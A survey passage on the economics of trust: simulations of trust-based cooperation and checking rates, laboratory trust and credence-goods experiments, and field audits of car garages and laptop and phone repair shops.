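Most of the gain from checking less comes from the first reduction. Cutting the checking rate from 4 to 2 percent gains an honest pair almost nothing, but it gives a defector enough time to earn more than the pair does. Han and colleagues accordingly find that trust-based cooperation is most common at an intermediate checking rate. When checking barely reduces a player's payoff and players check too rarely, adding trust-based strategies to the population reduces cooperation, because defectors multiply where careful tit-for-tat players would have kept them out.

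Which types survive also depends on the stakes. If the payoffs are very small relative to the cost of a check, players who always defect take over. If the payoffs are a thousand times larger and relationships last only 20 rounds, trust-based defection dominates, because the gain from a single betrayal outweighs the gains from later cooperation. Longer relationships allow trust-based cooperation to survive at higher stakes.

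### Where trust helps

Perret and colleagues extend the analysis to games with other values of T and S. They keep the standard parameters, with a population of 100. From time to time a player compares her average payoff with that of another player and copies his strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(difference in payoff)))

With β = 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more per round 52.5 percent of the time, and someone who earns the same 50 percent of the time. Success therefore only slightly influences each decision, and a strategy that earns less can spread by luck.

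In the prisoner's dilemma (T above 1, S below 0), trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy at intermediate checking costs, and always defecting is the most common at high ones. Adding the trust-based strategies increases cooperation at every checking cost studied.

Trust-based cooperation is also common in the stag hunt (T below 1, S below 0), where each player wants to cooperate if the other does, as two wise players do in the joint project. But trust-based strategies add little to the overall level of cooperation there. Tit-for-tat helps cooperation start, and then players who always cooperate take over because checking lowers a player's payoff and they never check. Trust-based strategies also have a limited effect in the snowdrift game (T above 1, S above 0), where a player prefers to cooperate if the other defects. Across the games, they generally help cooperation most where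 the temptation to defect is strong.

Mistakes change the result for the stag hunt. If each player has a 2 percent chance per round of doing the opposite of what she intended, 87 percent of pairs will make at least one mistake in 50 rounds, and a single mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts a chain of retaliation. Trust-based cooperators miss three quarters of the mistakes made after trust is established because they are not checking. Perret and colleagues find that when players make mistakes, trust-based strategies increase cooperation in all three games, most of all in the prisoner's dilemma at error rates of about 2 or 3 percent. Trust-based cooperation becomes rarer as errors increase but is still fairly common at an error rate of 5 percent.

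The best amount of checking depends on the game. Lowering the checking rate from 25 to 4 percent increases cooperation in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game but reduces it in the prisoner's dilemma, where defectors gain most from the extra time between checks.

Güth and colleagues treat discernment as part of a player's type. It lowers her payoff in every encounter, and she uses it before the relationship starts. Perret and colleagues treat it as a rule of thumb, which lowers her payoff most at the beginning and little once a partner has a good record. The rule lowers payoffs less overall, but it relies only on a partner's past behaviour, so someone who behaves well until others trust him can defeat it for a while. A player who can recognise types would refuse him at the start.

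Perret and colleagues fix θ and p in advance, so players cannot evolve towards more or less checking. They also assume that a player who has lost trust in a partner never regains it. They put trusting players at a disadvantage by assuming that trust-based defectors know exactly when their partners stop checking every round.

### How players learn

These results depend on assumptions about how types spread. In Güth and colleagues' model, the population keeps following the same closed loop around the rest point. They prove that this holds for many speeds of adjustment, provided that the shares change continuously and that the direction each one moves depends only on the other. If a few players also changed type at random, the population would spiral inwards and settle. If the shares instead changed once per generation, the population would overshoot each time and the cycles would widen. The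 feedback between honesty and discernment is less sensitive to these assumptions than the endless cycling is.

Perret and colleagues assume that new strategies appear so rarely that one strategy takes over the population before the next arrives. The frequencies in their results are therefore the share of time that the whole population uses each strategy. Their model cannot produce a lasting mixture of people who check and people who do not, which is central to the other models.

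*An N-player Trust game* (Towers, O'Neill and colleagues, 2017) compares two learning rules in one game. Players choose to be investors, honest trustees or dishonest trustees. When they copy more successful players, investors disappear, even if only one player in a thousand is dishonest at the start. When they instead choose the option that seems best but sometimes misjudge it, the population settles at a steady mix. In one example, 21 percent are investors, 29 percent honest trustees and 50 percent dishonest trustees. Investors still earn the least, about 1.2 each compared with 2.1 for dishonest trustees, so trust survives there only because players sometimes misjudge which option is best.

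*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a game between users and developers of AI systems. Users can adopt a system, refuse it, or use strategies based on checking, and developers can build safe or unsafe systems. A safe system is worth 4 per round to a user. Safety costs a developer 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1, so it is users' checks that restrain developers. In one version, strategies spread through a very large population in proportion to their success. In the other, players use Q-learning: each keeps a running estimate of what every strategy has earned, usually picks the best and occasionally tries one at random.

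| Learning process | Developers' conduct as the cost of a check rises |
|---|---|
| Growth in proportion to success | Safe at low cost, cycles at 0.5, unsafe at 1 |
| Q-learning, slow updating, 1% random choices | Many still safe at 1, unsafe at 2 |
| Q-learning, slow updating, 10% random choices | 56% still safe at 2 |
| Q-learning, fast updating, 1% random choices | All unsafe at 1.5 |
| Q-learning, fast updating, 0.1% random choices | All unsafe at 1 |

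Random choices help because they keep some users checking after it no longer seems worthwhile. Fast learners stop checking as soon as developers behave well, and developers then have no reason to keep behaving well. The nosy minority in Güth and colleagues' model has the same effect as random choices.

Learning from experience can raise or lower trust. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust game in which two Q-learning players take turns as first mover. The players learn to trust and to honour trust if they give weight to past experience and future rewards. But in a 2026 model from *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Q-learning players keep fixed roles, and learning drives trust down. Players who swap roles can repay good or bad treatment in kind,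 which may explain part of the difference.

Experiments on how people learn have not settled which learning rule simulations should use. Zheng and colleagues cite one in which imitation accounted for about 62 percent of people's strategy choices. In later experiments they cite, people responded more to what others did than to what others earned, whereas most imitation models assume that people copy successful players. Q-learning does not make that assumption, but few experiments have tested Q-learning directly, and other learning rules may reproduce the same behaviour.

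## Laboratory experiments with people

In the simulations, researchers assume what players want and how they learn. In a laboratory, they can set the payoffs of a game, pay people according to the results, and watch how those people play.

### The investment game

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the best-known trust experiment, the investment game. According to EconPort's university summary of the same title, two strangers each have $10. The first mover can send any part of hers to the second mover. The experimenter triples it, and the second mover sends back as much or as little as he likes. They play once, and nobody, including the experimenters, can tell who made which decision, so reputation, contracts and punishment cannot affect their choices. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, he would return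 nothing, so she would send nothing.

Of 32 first movers, 30 sent money, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Second movers returned an average of $4.66, so first movers lost an average of 50 cents. Because the money sent was tripled, first movers would have broken even if second movers had returned a third of what they received, but they returned only 30 percent. Second movers differed widely, as one would expect from a model with several types. Among the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, while about four in ten returned more than the first mover had sent.

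Berg and colleagues then ran the game again with 28 new pairs who first read a summary of the earlier results.

| | No information | Saw earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.16 | $5.36 |
| Average returned | $4.66 | $6.46 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 30% | 40% |
| Second movers who returned $1 or nothing, among those sent more than $1 | 12 of 28 | 6 of 24 |

First movers gained $1.10 on average in the second version. The rise in the amount sent was not statistically significant, and the rise in returns was significant only at the 10 percent level. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, a replication of this second version, also found that people's choices varied less when they knew the history, but the patterns were weaker and more mixed than in the original.

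*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications of the trust game, with more than 23,000 participants in total. First movers sent less in Africa, when the second mover was simulated, and when only some participants, chosen at random, received their earnings. Second movers returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenter multiplied the money by a smaller number. An earlier version, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 experiments and attributed about 40 percent of the variation in trust and 30 percent of the variation in trustworthiness to differences in how researchers ran the game. A figure from one laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of q, the share of trustworthy people in a population.

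q can vary widely in yes-or-no versions of the game, which are closer to the basic trust game. In an experiment by James Cox and Cary Deck that EconPort describes, 17 of 30 first movers trusted their partners, and 13 of those 17 partners kept everything. The other four honoured trust, which gave their first movers $7.50 each, so first movers who trusted earned $1.76 on average. In two other experiments, described below, 79 and 90 percent of partners honoured trust.

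### What the money sent measures

A first mover in the trust game may send money because she expects some back or because she likes giving. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, added two games to separate such motives. In one, the second mover cannot return anything, so whatever people send is a gift. In the other, the second mover receives the money automatically, so whatever he returns cannot be a response to being trusted. If people send an average of $5 in the trust game and $3 when nothing can be returned, the hope of a return accounts for only the $2 difference.

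Cox found that people sent less when the money could not come back, and returned less when nobody had chosen to send it. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the design with Americans recruited online. First movers again sent less when the money could not come back, but second movers did not return significantly less when the money had arrived automatically. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, had already reported the same pattern with another group of online workers.

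A first mover in the basic trust game needs to know only how likely her partner is to honour trust, not why. The failed replications bear instead on whether trusting a partner makes him behave better. If second movers return money mainly because they are generous, sending them money reveals how generous they are but does little to make them more generous.

Treating the game as an investment also fails to explain why people play it. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf et al. (2006) cite a survey by Colin Camerer in which the average return to trust is about zero. They point out that people who saw the game only as a risky investment would repeatedly be making bad investments.

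### Trust as an obligation

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that people trust strangers largely because they think they ought to. In their game, a first mover either keeps $5 or gives it to a partner, for whom it becomes $20. The partner then returns $10 or keeps everything. A first mover who cares only about her average earnings would therefore give the money only if she thought the chance of getting $10 back was at least 50 percent.

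In two experiments, researchers asked first movers how likely their partner was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would need before betting $5 on a lottery to win $10.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that the partner would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning needed to enter the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| People who would have trusted if they had treated the partner as a lottery | 30% | 30% |
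| People who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who returned money | 79% | 90% |

Judging by their answers, most of these participants were defensive players. They wanted better than even odds before trusting, and they underestimated how many partners would honour that trust. Yet most of them trusted, and this was the right choice, because giving up the $5 returned an average of $7.90 in the first experiment and $9 in the second.

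Generosity does not seem to explain the difference. People were no more willing to bet on a coin when a win would also pay another person, and they trusted no less when nobody could see their decision. This is hard to reconcile with Cox's result, in which part of the money sent looks like a gift. The experiments use different games, and Cox lets people choose how much to send, which leaves more room for small gifts.

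Dunning and colleagues gave 121 students in one experiment, and 97 in another, two games with the same payoffs. If the first mover refused to trust her partner, each player got $5. If she trusted him, each got $10 if he honoured her trust; otherwise he got $15 and she got nothing. In one game the partner moved second. In the other the two moved at once, and the instructions resembled those of a prisoner's dilemma. Since the partner's choice affected the result only if the first mover took the risk, she faced the same bet in both games. When the partner moved second, 63 percent of students in the first experiment and 56 percent in the second took the bet. When the two moved at once, 31 and 36 percent did. Students were somewhat more pessimistic about their partners in the simultaneous game, but Dunning and colleagues calculate that this accounts for only part of the difference. Afterwards,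 many students saw no resemblance between the two games.

The researchers think people hesitate to insult a stranger by implying he is dishonest. To test this, they had some partners decide by coin flip, so that refusing to trust them would not reflect on anyone's character. The coin gave first movers slightly better odds, but the share who trusted fell from 67 to 44 percent.

This seems to contradict the experiments by Bohnet and Zeckhauser, in which people demanded better odds from a human partner than from chance. The results may differ because refusing a specific partner might insult that person, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants only set a minimum standard for partners in general.

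Evidence on feelings is consistent with the same explanation, although the link is modest. People who expected to feel more tense and guilty about refusing than about trusting were more likely to trust. These expected feelings accounted for 13 percent of the variation in decisions, compared with 9 percent for the expected chance of a reward and 0.3 percent for tolerance of risk. Of those who trusted, 41 percent said they did not want to or were ambivalent.

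The same reluctance may help a biased adviser. Dunning and colleagues cite work by Sunita Sah and others in which clients found it harder to reject financial advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser was insincere. In the boiler example, an engineer who admits to earning a commission might be harder to refuse. Groups may be less susceptible to this reluctance. In an experiment by Tamar Kugler and others, people who discussed the trust game together trusted less than people who decided alone, and missed out on gains as a result.

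### Guilt and what the other person expects

In the basic trust game, a trustworthy partner suffers a fixed psychological penalty for exploiting someone. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016), in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, instead assume that his guilt depends on how much he disappoints the person who trusted him. Their paper is theoretical and helps interpret earlier experiments.

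If the first mover refuses, each player gets 1. If she trusts, the partner either shares, and each gets 2, or keeps everything, and he gets 4 and she gets 0. Suppose that she expects him to share with probability α. She then expects to receive 2α, so that is her disappointment if he keeps everything. If his sensitivity to guilt is θ, keeping is worth 4 − 2θα to him, and sharing is worth 2. He therefore shares when

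θα > 1

He has to estimate α. If he is sure that she cares only about money, he can infer from her decision to trust him that α is at least one half, because otherwise she would have refused. A partner with θ above 2 then always shares, and one with θ below 1 never does. Between these values, his choice depends on what he thinks she expects.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested a game of this kind in 2006. Partners who thought the first mover expected more sharing were more likely to share, as the theory predicts. Attanasi and colleagues mention two later experimental papers that question whether guilt is the reason. People prone to guilt may also assume that others expect them to share, in which case the correlation would overstate how much expectations influence behavior.

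In one version of the game, a first mover who cared only about money would have trusted her partner only if she thought the partner was at least 50 percent likely to share. But only 19 of 45 partners thought her estimate was above 50 percent. In another version the threshold was 70 percent, and only 15 of 48 partners thought her estimate was above it. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that partners thought some first movers chose to trust because they did not want to disappoint their partners.

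In their model, guilt can lead people to trust partners who they expect will return nothing. Suppose that half of first movers feel guilt and trust everyone, the other half trust no one, and all partners keep everything. A partner then expects 4 half of the time and 1 otherwise, or 2.5 on average, so refusing him disappoints him by 1.5. For a first mover with a θ of 2, refusing is worth 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2 and being exploited is worth 0, so she trusts him. He keeps everything without guilt because he knows that she expects nothing back. This is an equilibrium in which self-interested partners gain from being trusted and have no reason to honour that trust. The pressure to trust resembles the obligation that Dunning and colleagues describe, except that most partners in their experiments did return money.

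### Refusing a necessary repair

The theory of the mechanic whom nobody hires predicts that honest experts will sometimes do the wrong repair to avoid looking greedy. Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues tested this prediction directly in *Doing Bad to Look Good* (2019), with 176 people in classes at the University of Amsterdam. A buyer needs a minor repair with probability 5/6 and a major one otherwise, and only the seller knows which. The seller earns 7 points for a major repair and 6 for a minor one, whatever the buyer needs. The buyer gets 10 points from the right repair and 5 from the wrong one. When the buyer needs a major repair, a minor one therefore gives both of them fewer points.

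Sellers decided in advance what they would do in each case. The researchers varied what buyers could learn and do.

| Conditions | Seller does a minor repair when that is needed | Seller does a minor repair when a major one is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 37% | 5% |
| Buyer and seller see each other | 49% | 4% |
| Buyer also rates the seller, and the researchers announce sellers' choices to the class | 70% | 10% |
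| Buyer and seller see each other, and the buyer divides 15 extra points between them | 83% | 34% |

Being seen, and even being announced to the class, made sellers less greedy but did not significantly increase harmful minor repairs. The chance of a reward also made sellers less greedy, but it significantly increased those repairs. Buyers gave sellers about 1.9 points more after a minor repair than after a major one. A seller who did a minor repair when the buyer needed a major one therefore lost 1 point but gained about 1.9, while the buyer lost 5.

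Buyers had reason to be suspicious, since only 45 percent of the major repairs in this condition were necessary. But sellers had lowered that share by avoiding necessary major repairs. If they had avoided them only 5 percent of the time, as they did when anonymous, the share would have been about 53 percent. Advisers who want to look unbiased have the same effect in Morris's model.

The researchers also used the anonymous round to measure each seller's honesty. In that round, 36 percent of sellers always chose the repair that the buyer needed (the honest group), and 60 percent always chose the major one (the selfish group). When rewards were available, the honest group did needless harm in 25 percent of cases and the selfish group in 38 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this sample. About half of all sellers never did needless harm. The theory therefore describes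 only a minority of honest people well.

These buyers could not refuse a repair, so the experiment could not show whether the market would collapse. In 2010, Brit Grosskopf and Rajiv Sarin ran a repeated game that was much closer to the theory and included some computerised players. They found no significant effect of reputation, good or bad. Soraperra and colleagues think their simpler game made it easier for people to see that a harmful act could improve their image. They also cite an experiment by Wonsuk Chung and Rick Harbaugh that supports Morris more directly, in which even unbiased experts lied when listeners were unsure whether an expert was biased.

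### Honest mistakes and ratings

In the Amsterdam experiment, sellers always knew what was wrong. *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*, a preliminary working paper by Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021), separates honesty from competence in an online experiment with 297 experts and 324 buyers. Half of the buyers needed an expensive service, and the other half needed a cheap one they could carry out themselves. The expert ran a test, gave advice, and earned more if the buyer bought the expensive service. In some groups the test was always right. In others it was right only three quarters of the time, so an honest expert could give bad advice by mistake. In a third set of groups the test was right, but each service worked only two thirds of the time.

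With an accurate test, a buyer would earn 23 on average by consulting an honest expert, 19 by consulting a dishonest one, and 20 by consulting nobody. Consulting an expert therefore raises a buyer's average earnings if more than a quarter of experts are honest, and most were. The table shows the share of experts who recommended the expensive service when the test indicated the cheap one.

| | Test and service reliable | Test right 75% of the time | Service works 67% of the time |
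|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot rate experts | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| Buyers can rate experts | 6% | 8% | 8% |

Benabou and Laroque's theory implies that honest errors make dishonest advisers harder to detect, so Schniter and colleagues expected more dishonesty when tests or services were unreliable. They did not find it. They report in their summary that uncertainty reduced dishonesty, but the differences were not statistically significant. Ratings reduced dishonesty when the researchers combined all the groups, but not significantly in any single group.

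Buyers were willing to defer to a better-informed expert. In the first round, before any ratings existed, between 77 and 96 percent of those advised to buy the expensive service did so. Dishonest advice made an "unsatisfied" rating 71 percentage points more likely when the test was accurate, but only about 25 points more likely when tests could be wrong, and many buyers then gave experts the benefit of the doubt. This was reasonable, because with 8 percent of experts dishonest, a buyer who had paid for the wrong service should have put the chance of dishonesty at only about 25 percent. But when a service failed by pure chance, an "unsatisfied" rating became 27 points more likely, although the expert could not have prevented the failure. Such ratings depend on luck as well as honesty, and in this experiment they did not raise the combined gains when there was uncertainty.

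### Lying and believing

Experts in these games gave only simple recommendations, but other experiments allow richer messages and test the theory of Crawford and Sobel, in which a biased sender can reveal only a limited amount of information. *Are We Strategically Naïve or Guided by Trust and Trustworthiness*, by Li, Özer and Subramanian, reviews this work. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that senders revealed more than the theory allows and that receivers relied on messages more than they should. Many later experiments have found the same, including some in which the theory predicts that messages will carry no information.

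One of the two main explanations is that people dislike lying and are inclined to believe others. In a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy that Schniter and colleagues summarise, people were less willing to obtain a division of money by sending a false message than by choosing it directly. About 80 percent of receivers followed the messages. In a later experiment, Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz let receivers pay to punish senders. This did not significantly reduce lying, but receivers believed the messages more often.

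The other explanation, called level-k thinking, is that people are selfish but reason only a few steps ahead. For example, the engineer who wants the firm to spend 1 more than it should might add only 1 to her recommendation because she doesn't allow for managers discounting her advice. Managers who do not think even that far would believe her. Cai and Wang found that level-k thinking could explain their results. In a 2010 experiment, Joseph Wang and others tracked senders' eyes and found that the payoffs senders looked at most fit the number of steps of reasoning their messages implied.

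One message can fit both explanations. In Kartik's model with a lying cost of k = 1, the engineer also adds almost 1 to a large need. To tell the explanations apart, Li and colleagues used existing data from an experiment in which a supplier tells a retailer how well a product is likely to sell, and the retailer then decides how much shelf space to give it. The supplier earns more when the product gets more space, whatever its true prospects. The supplier can choose among 81 messages and the retailer among 181 amounts of space.

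A supplier who cares only about money should send whichever message she thinks will bring her the most space, whatever the product's true prospects and however few steps ahead she reasons. If her messages are more favorable when the prospects are better, either something other than money restrains her or she is not thinking strategically at all.

Li and colleagues fitted both explanations, trust and trustworthiness on the one hand and limited reasoning on the other, to individual people's choices. They compared how well each matched the data, predicted choices that they had held back, and reproduced the effect of a change in the experiment. Trust and trustworthiness did better. They conclude that firms can improve communication by building trust. If limited reasoning had been the better explanation, firms would have had to rely on monitoring, contracts or penalties. The result applies most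 clearly where the sender always wants more. When the sender wants only slightly more than the truth justifies, as in Cai and Wang's experiment, limited reasoning and dislike of lying are harder to tell apart.

Soraperra and colleagues review experiments in which people report the result of a private random draw and earn more for a higher number. Some theories of lying aversion allow people who drew the highest number to report a lower one in order to look honest. The evidence for this is weak, though a study of nuns by Verena Utikal and Urs Fischbacher found indirect signs of it.

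### Enforcement and initial beliefs

The buyers in Schniter and colleagues' experiment judged experts by results. Employers can judge workers the same way, and can also commit to paying them. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, tested how judging by results and committing to pay interact with trust, which they define as a belief in other people's trustworthiness. Each of their markets had seven employers and ten workers and ran for 15 rounds. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 9. A worker who accepted was free to choose a lower level. Effort e gave the employer 100 with probability e/10 and 10 otherwise, so she saw the result but could not be sure whether effort or luck had caused it. Maximum effort cost the worker 15 and produced joint gains of 71, compared with 14 from minimum effort.

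Before play, the researchers showed employers a real example from an earlier experiment. Some saw a market in which workers had responded to high wages with high effort, and others saw one in which workers had done little at any wage. This changed the employers' beliefs without changing the workers. The researchers also varied what employers could do, and ran five markets for each combination.

| Wage promises | Employer can recognise workers from earlier rounds | Effect of more trusting initial beliefs on the gains from trade |
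|---|---|---|
| Not binding | No | None |
| Binding | No | Temporary |
| Binding | Yes | Large and lasting |

When wages were not binding, employers promised a lot and paid little, and workers soon learned to do little in return. Binding wages let workers who return favours respond to a good offer, but the rest still did the minimum. If a wage of 40 gets maximum effort from workers who return favours and minimum effort from the others, the employer earns 51 from each of the former and loses 21 on each of the latter. A wage of 6 gets minimum effort and earns her 13 per worker, so the high wage is better only if more than 47 percent of workers return favours. Employers who started out optimistic gradually learned that high wages did not pay on average, and reduced them.

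An employer who can recognise workers does not need such good odds. If 40 percent of workers return favours, offering 40 to a stranger earns her 7.8 on average, which is 5.2 less than the safe option. But one good result raises the chance that this worker is a reciprocator from 40 to 86 percent, and hiring him again then earns her about 41. Even if she rehires him only once, the trial pays for itself on average. Employers who began with pessimistic beliefs never made the trial, so they never found out whether their workers would reciprocate. Both outcomes are equilibria, like the high and low rates of commitment in the joint project, and the initial beliefs determined which one the market reached.

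This calculation leaves out selfish workers who work hard for a while to keep a high wage. Like the self-interested partners in the 20-round trust game, they would stop working hard near the end. Bartling and colleagues did observe a sharp drop in effort in the last rounds of the trusting markets.

In a further version, employers could see the results of all workers, including those they had never hired. Enforcement was then strong enough to replace trust, as complete contracts would. At intermediate levels of enforcement, trust and enforcement support each other, so a campaign to make people more trusting may achieve little where they cannot enforce promises. Bartling and colleagues also cite experiments, including one by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in 2006, in which sanctions and restrictions made workers behave worse.

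### Types, stakes and priors in the laboratory

Experimenters cannot see a person's type, so they assign it through payoffs or infer it from choices. Both methods have weaknesses. Yoder and Haynes's experiment on reassurance suggested that paying someone to prefer cooperation may not remove her own caution. Soraperra and colleagues inferred honesty from a single anonymous round, which always came last, so what sellers did earlier may have affected their choices in it. Schniter and colleagues asked each expert for only two decisions, one for each possible test result, and applied them to three rounds of buyers.

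The stakes in these experiments are small. Sellers and buyers in Amsterdam earned an average of 7.30 euros, and the experts in the online market earned $5.70. When Dunning and colleagues asked people why they had trusted a stranger, the usual answer was that it was only $5. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some of them had refused to bet the same $5 on a lottery. Still, an obligation to be polite may outweigh $5 but not $50,000. Money mattered even at this level, since fewer people trusted when the game was hypothetical.

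A Bayesian game also requires a prior, and experimenters usually tell participants the part that concerns facts. The Amsterdam buyers knew that five repairs in six were minor, but nobody told them how many sellers were honest. The first movers in Dunning and colleagues' game had to guess the share of trustworthy partners, and in one experiment they guessed 45 percent when the true share was 79 percent. Those who refused to trust would not have discovered their error by playing.

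Competence is the hardest quality to reproduce in an experiment. Buyers in the online market knew that every expert's test was right three quarters of the time. But the firm with the ageing boiler does not know how often its engineer is right, and the engineer may not know either.

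## Field evidence: repairs, audits and medicine

A driver collects her car from the garage and it runs well, but she does not know whether the part on the bill was worn out, or even whether the mechanic replaced it. If the car breaks down a month later, she cannot tell whether he cheated her, made a mistake, or did good work on a car that then developed another fault. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers must take their quality on trust even after using them. Medical treatment, legal work and financial advice are other examples.

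Markets for repairs, audits and medicine are a natural test of the models because real sellers differ in honesty and skill and do not know they are being studied. A seller can sell more work than the customer needs (overtreatment), sell too little (undertreatment), or bill for work not done (overcharging). Researchers can detect these practices by damaging a working machine in a known way and sending someone to have it repaired.

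### Cars with five known faults

The German Automobile Association regularly tests garages, and Rasch and Waibel (2015) analysed its tests from 2006 and from 2008 to 2010 in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* Members offered cars that were due for an inspection, and experts gave each car five faults: a dead licence-plate lamp, too little air in the spare wheel, a loose exhaust, low coolant, and a headlight pointing at the ground. Carmakers' inspection checklists include all five. The association agreed to whatever the garage recommended and afterwards compared the bill with the work done on the car.

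Rasch and Waibel studied 134 garages, all companies required to publish accounts. Six, or 4.5 percent, billed for a repair they had not done. The true rate of overcharging may be higher, because the test could not detect a garage that charged too much for work it did. The last column of the table gives the estimated change in the chance of overcharging for each characteristic, with the others held constant.

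| | Six garages that overcharged | 128 that did not | Change in the chance of overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competitors within 10 km than the median garage | 17% | 52% | −7.8 points |
| Debts greater than assets | 50% | 12% | +11.4 points |
| Average number of faults found, out of five | 3.0 | 4.3 | −4.1 points per fault |
| Within 1.5 km of a motorway | 50% | 27% | +7.7 points |

In Rasch and Waibel's model, these differences come from what a garage risks by cheating. Where many garages are close together, a second opinion takes little time, so customers are more likely to seek one. A company near bankruptcy loses less if a customer walks away, because limited liability lets it leave its bills unpaid. Garages near a motorway repair the cars of stranded strangers, who are unlikely to return. A skilled garage has lower costs, so it earns more on an honest small job, which it is sure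 to keep. If it recommends a bigger repair than the car needs, the customer may go elsewhere.

Six cases are weak evidence, because even if competition had no effect, one or none of the six would be in the more competitive half about one time in ten. The motorway effect is not statistically significant when the two groups are compared directly, or when Rasch and Waibel add 25 garages from one chain and leave out finances. In the journal version, Rasch and Waibel (2018) present only the effect of competition as a finding and use the other characteristics as controls.

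The link with competence is the hardest to interpret. None of the six garages found all five faults, but a garage that has fixed everything on the list also has less left to bill falsely. Rasch and Waibel cannot tell a dishonest bill from a careless one either. The 134 garages missed about 102 of 670 faults. Managers in the boiler example could look for bias by checking which way an engineer's errors ran. By that test, these garages look more incompetent than dishonest, since they lose the price of a repair when they miss a fault. But a mechanic who charges for a full inspection and skips half of it also misses faults.

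Overcharging seems to be rare in American garages too. Rasch and Waibel cite Henry Schneider, who found it on 3 of his 51 undercover visits, at an average of $32. Overtreatment and undertreatment were pervasive, and he found no evidence that concern for reputation reduced them.

### Customers who show what they know

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) chose a fault any repairer should be able to fix, so that price differences would reflect honesty rather than skill. They loosened the memory modules in 12 identical laptops, which left the screen black and made the machine beep. A repairer who opens the case can see the problem at once and fix it by pushing the modules back in, without new parts.

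In 2015 and 2016 the researchers sent the laptops to 119 shops in five German cities, and 116 of the shops repaired them. Before each visit the researchers emailed the shop and varied what the customer claimed to know. The person who dropped off the laptop did not know what the email had said.

| What the customer's email said | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | €38 |
| The memory modules may be the problem (correct) | €45 |
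| Go ahead if the repair costs less than €50 | €47 |
| The main board may be the problem (wrong) | €67, leaving out one bill of €450 |
| Go ahead if the repair costs less than €200 | €87 |

Shops charged 36 euros on average for a diagnosis, about what an honest repair should have cost in total. Even when the customer said nothing about the cause, 42 percent charged more than that. A customer's correct guess about the cause or a low price limit did not reduce the price, and about a third of shops exceeded the 50-euro limit. A wrong guess or a high limit raised the price substantially. Shops claimed to have done unrelated extra work in 10 of 46 such cases, compared with 5 of 71 others. Extra diagnostic effort is unlikely to explain the higher prices, because 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said that a wrong guess would probably or certainly not lengthen the repair.

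A customer's guess about the fault may show the shop how well she could check its work. If she blames the main board, she would probably believe a bill for repairing it. The website that the researchers used lists both causes for the same beep, so a customer cannot know which guess is right. Even the correct guess did not lower the price, so she does best not to offer one.

Customers do better when they state a firm diagnosis. For *Uncovering sophisticated discrimination with the help of credence goods markups*, Hall, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023) took iPhones with deliberately broken charging ports to 163 repair shops in Antalya, Turkey. Some customers said they knew the charging port was defective and asked for its repair, while others said they had no idea what was wrong. Some customers were Turkish and others were Syrian refugees.

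| Average price in Turkish lira | Customer names the fault | Customer does not know the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish customer | 95 | 128 |
| Syrian customer | 103 | 158 |

Customers who named the fault paid 99 lira on average, and those who did not paid 143. Naming the fault, unlike the German customers' guesses, left the shop little room to invent a more expensive problem. Part of the difference may be a charge for diagnosis, but Hall and colleagues think prices varied too much between shops for this to be the main reason.

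Syrians paid significantly more than Turks only when they did not know the fault. The difference was 30 lira, and it was significant at the 5 percent level on only one of two tests. Hall and colleagues suggest that some sellers feel less guilt about cheating members of a minority, but cheat them only when the customer cannot notice. If so, a seller's honesty depends on who the customer is, whereas the trust game treats it as a fixed trait.

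Customers gain less by mentioning another expert than by naming the fault. Kerschbamer and colleagues describe an experiment in which customers told computer repairers they had already consulted a competitor. This did not lower the price, perhaps because the repairers assumed a customer making a second visit would not make a third. In another experiment, a patient told dentists he had sent his X-ray to an online service and was waiting for its advice. The dentists recommended unnecessary treatment almost as often as before.

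### Reviews by customers who cannot judge the repair

In 2017 Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with the same fault to 58 shops in Berlin that had at least three online reviews. All 58 repaired them. Shops with reviews above the median charged 43 euros on average, and those below it charged 60.

In Jullien and Park's model, reputation works because buyers report accurately whether a seller told the truth. The Berlin reviewers could not know whether their repairs had been necessary, and their star ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and the computer worked. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that shops that visibly treat customers well also cheat them less in ways customers cannot see. Another possible reason is that reviewers reward low prices, since comments that a shop was cheap also went with higher ratings. But in the first experiment, the badly rated shops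 also raised their prices most when the customer's guess was wrong or her limit was high, which higher costs would not explain.

The review site Yelp marks some reviews as less reliable. Shops with more praise in these reviews tended to charge higher prices. One explanation is that shops that arrange their own praise are also more willing to overcharge.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

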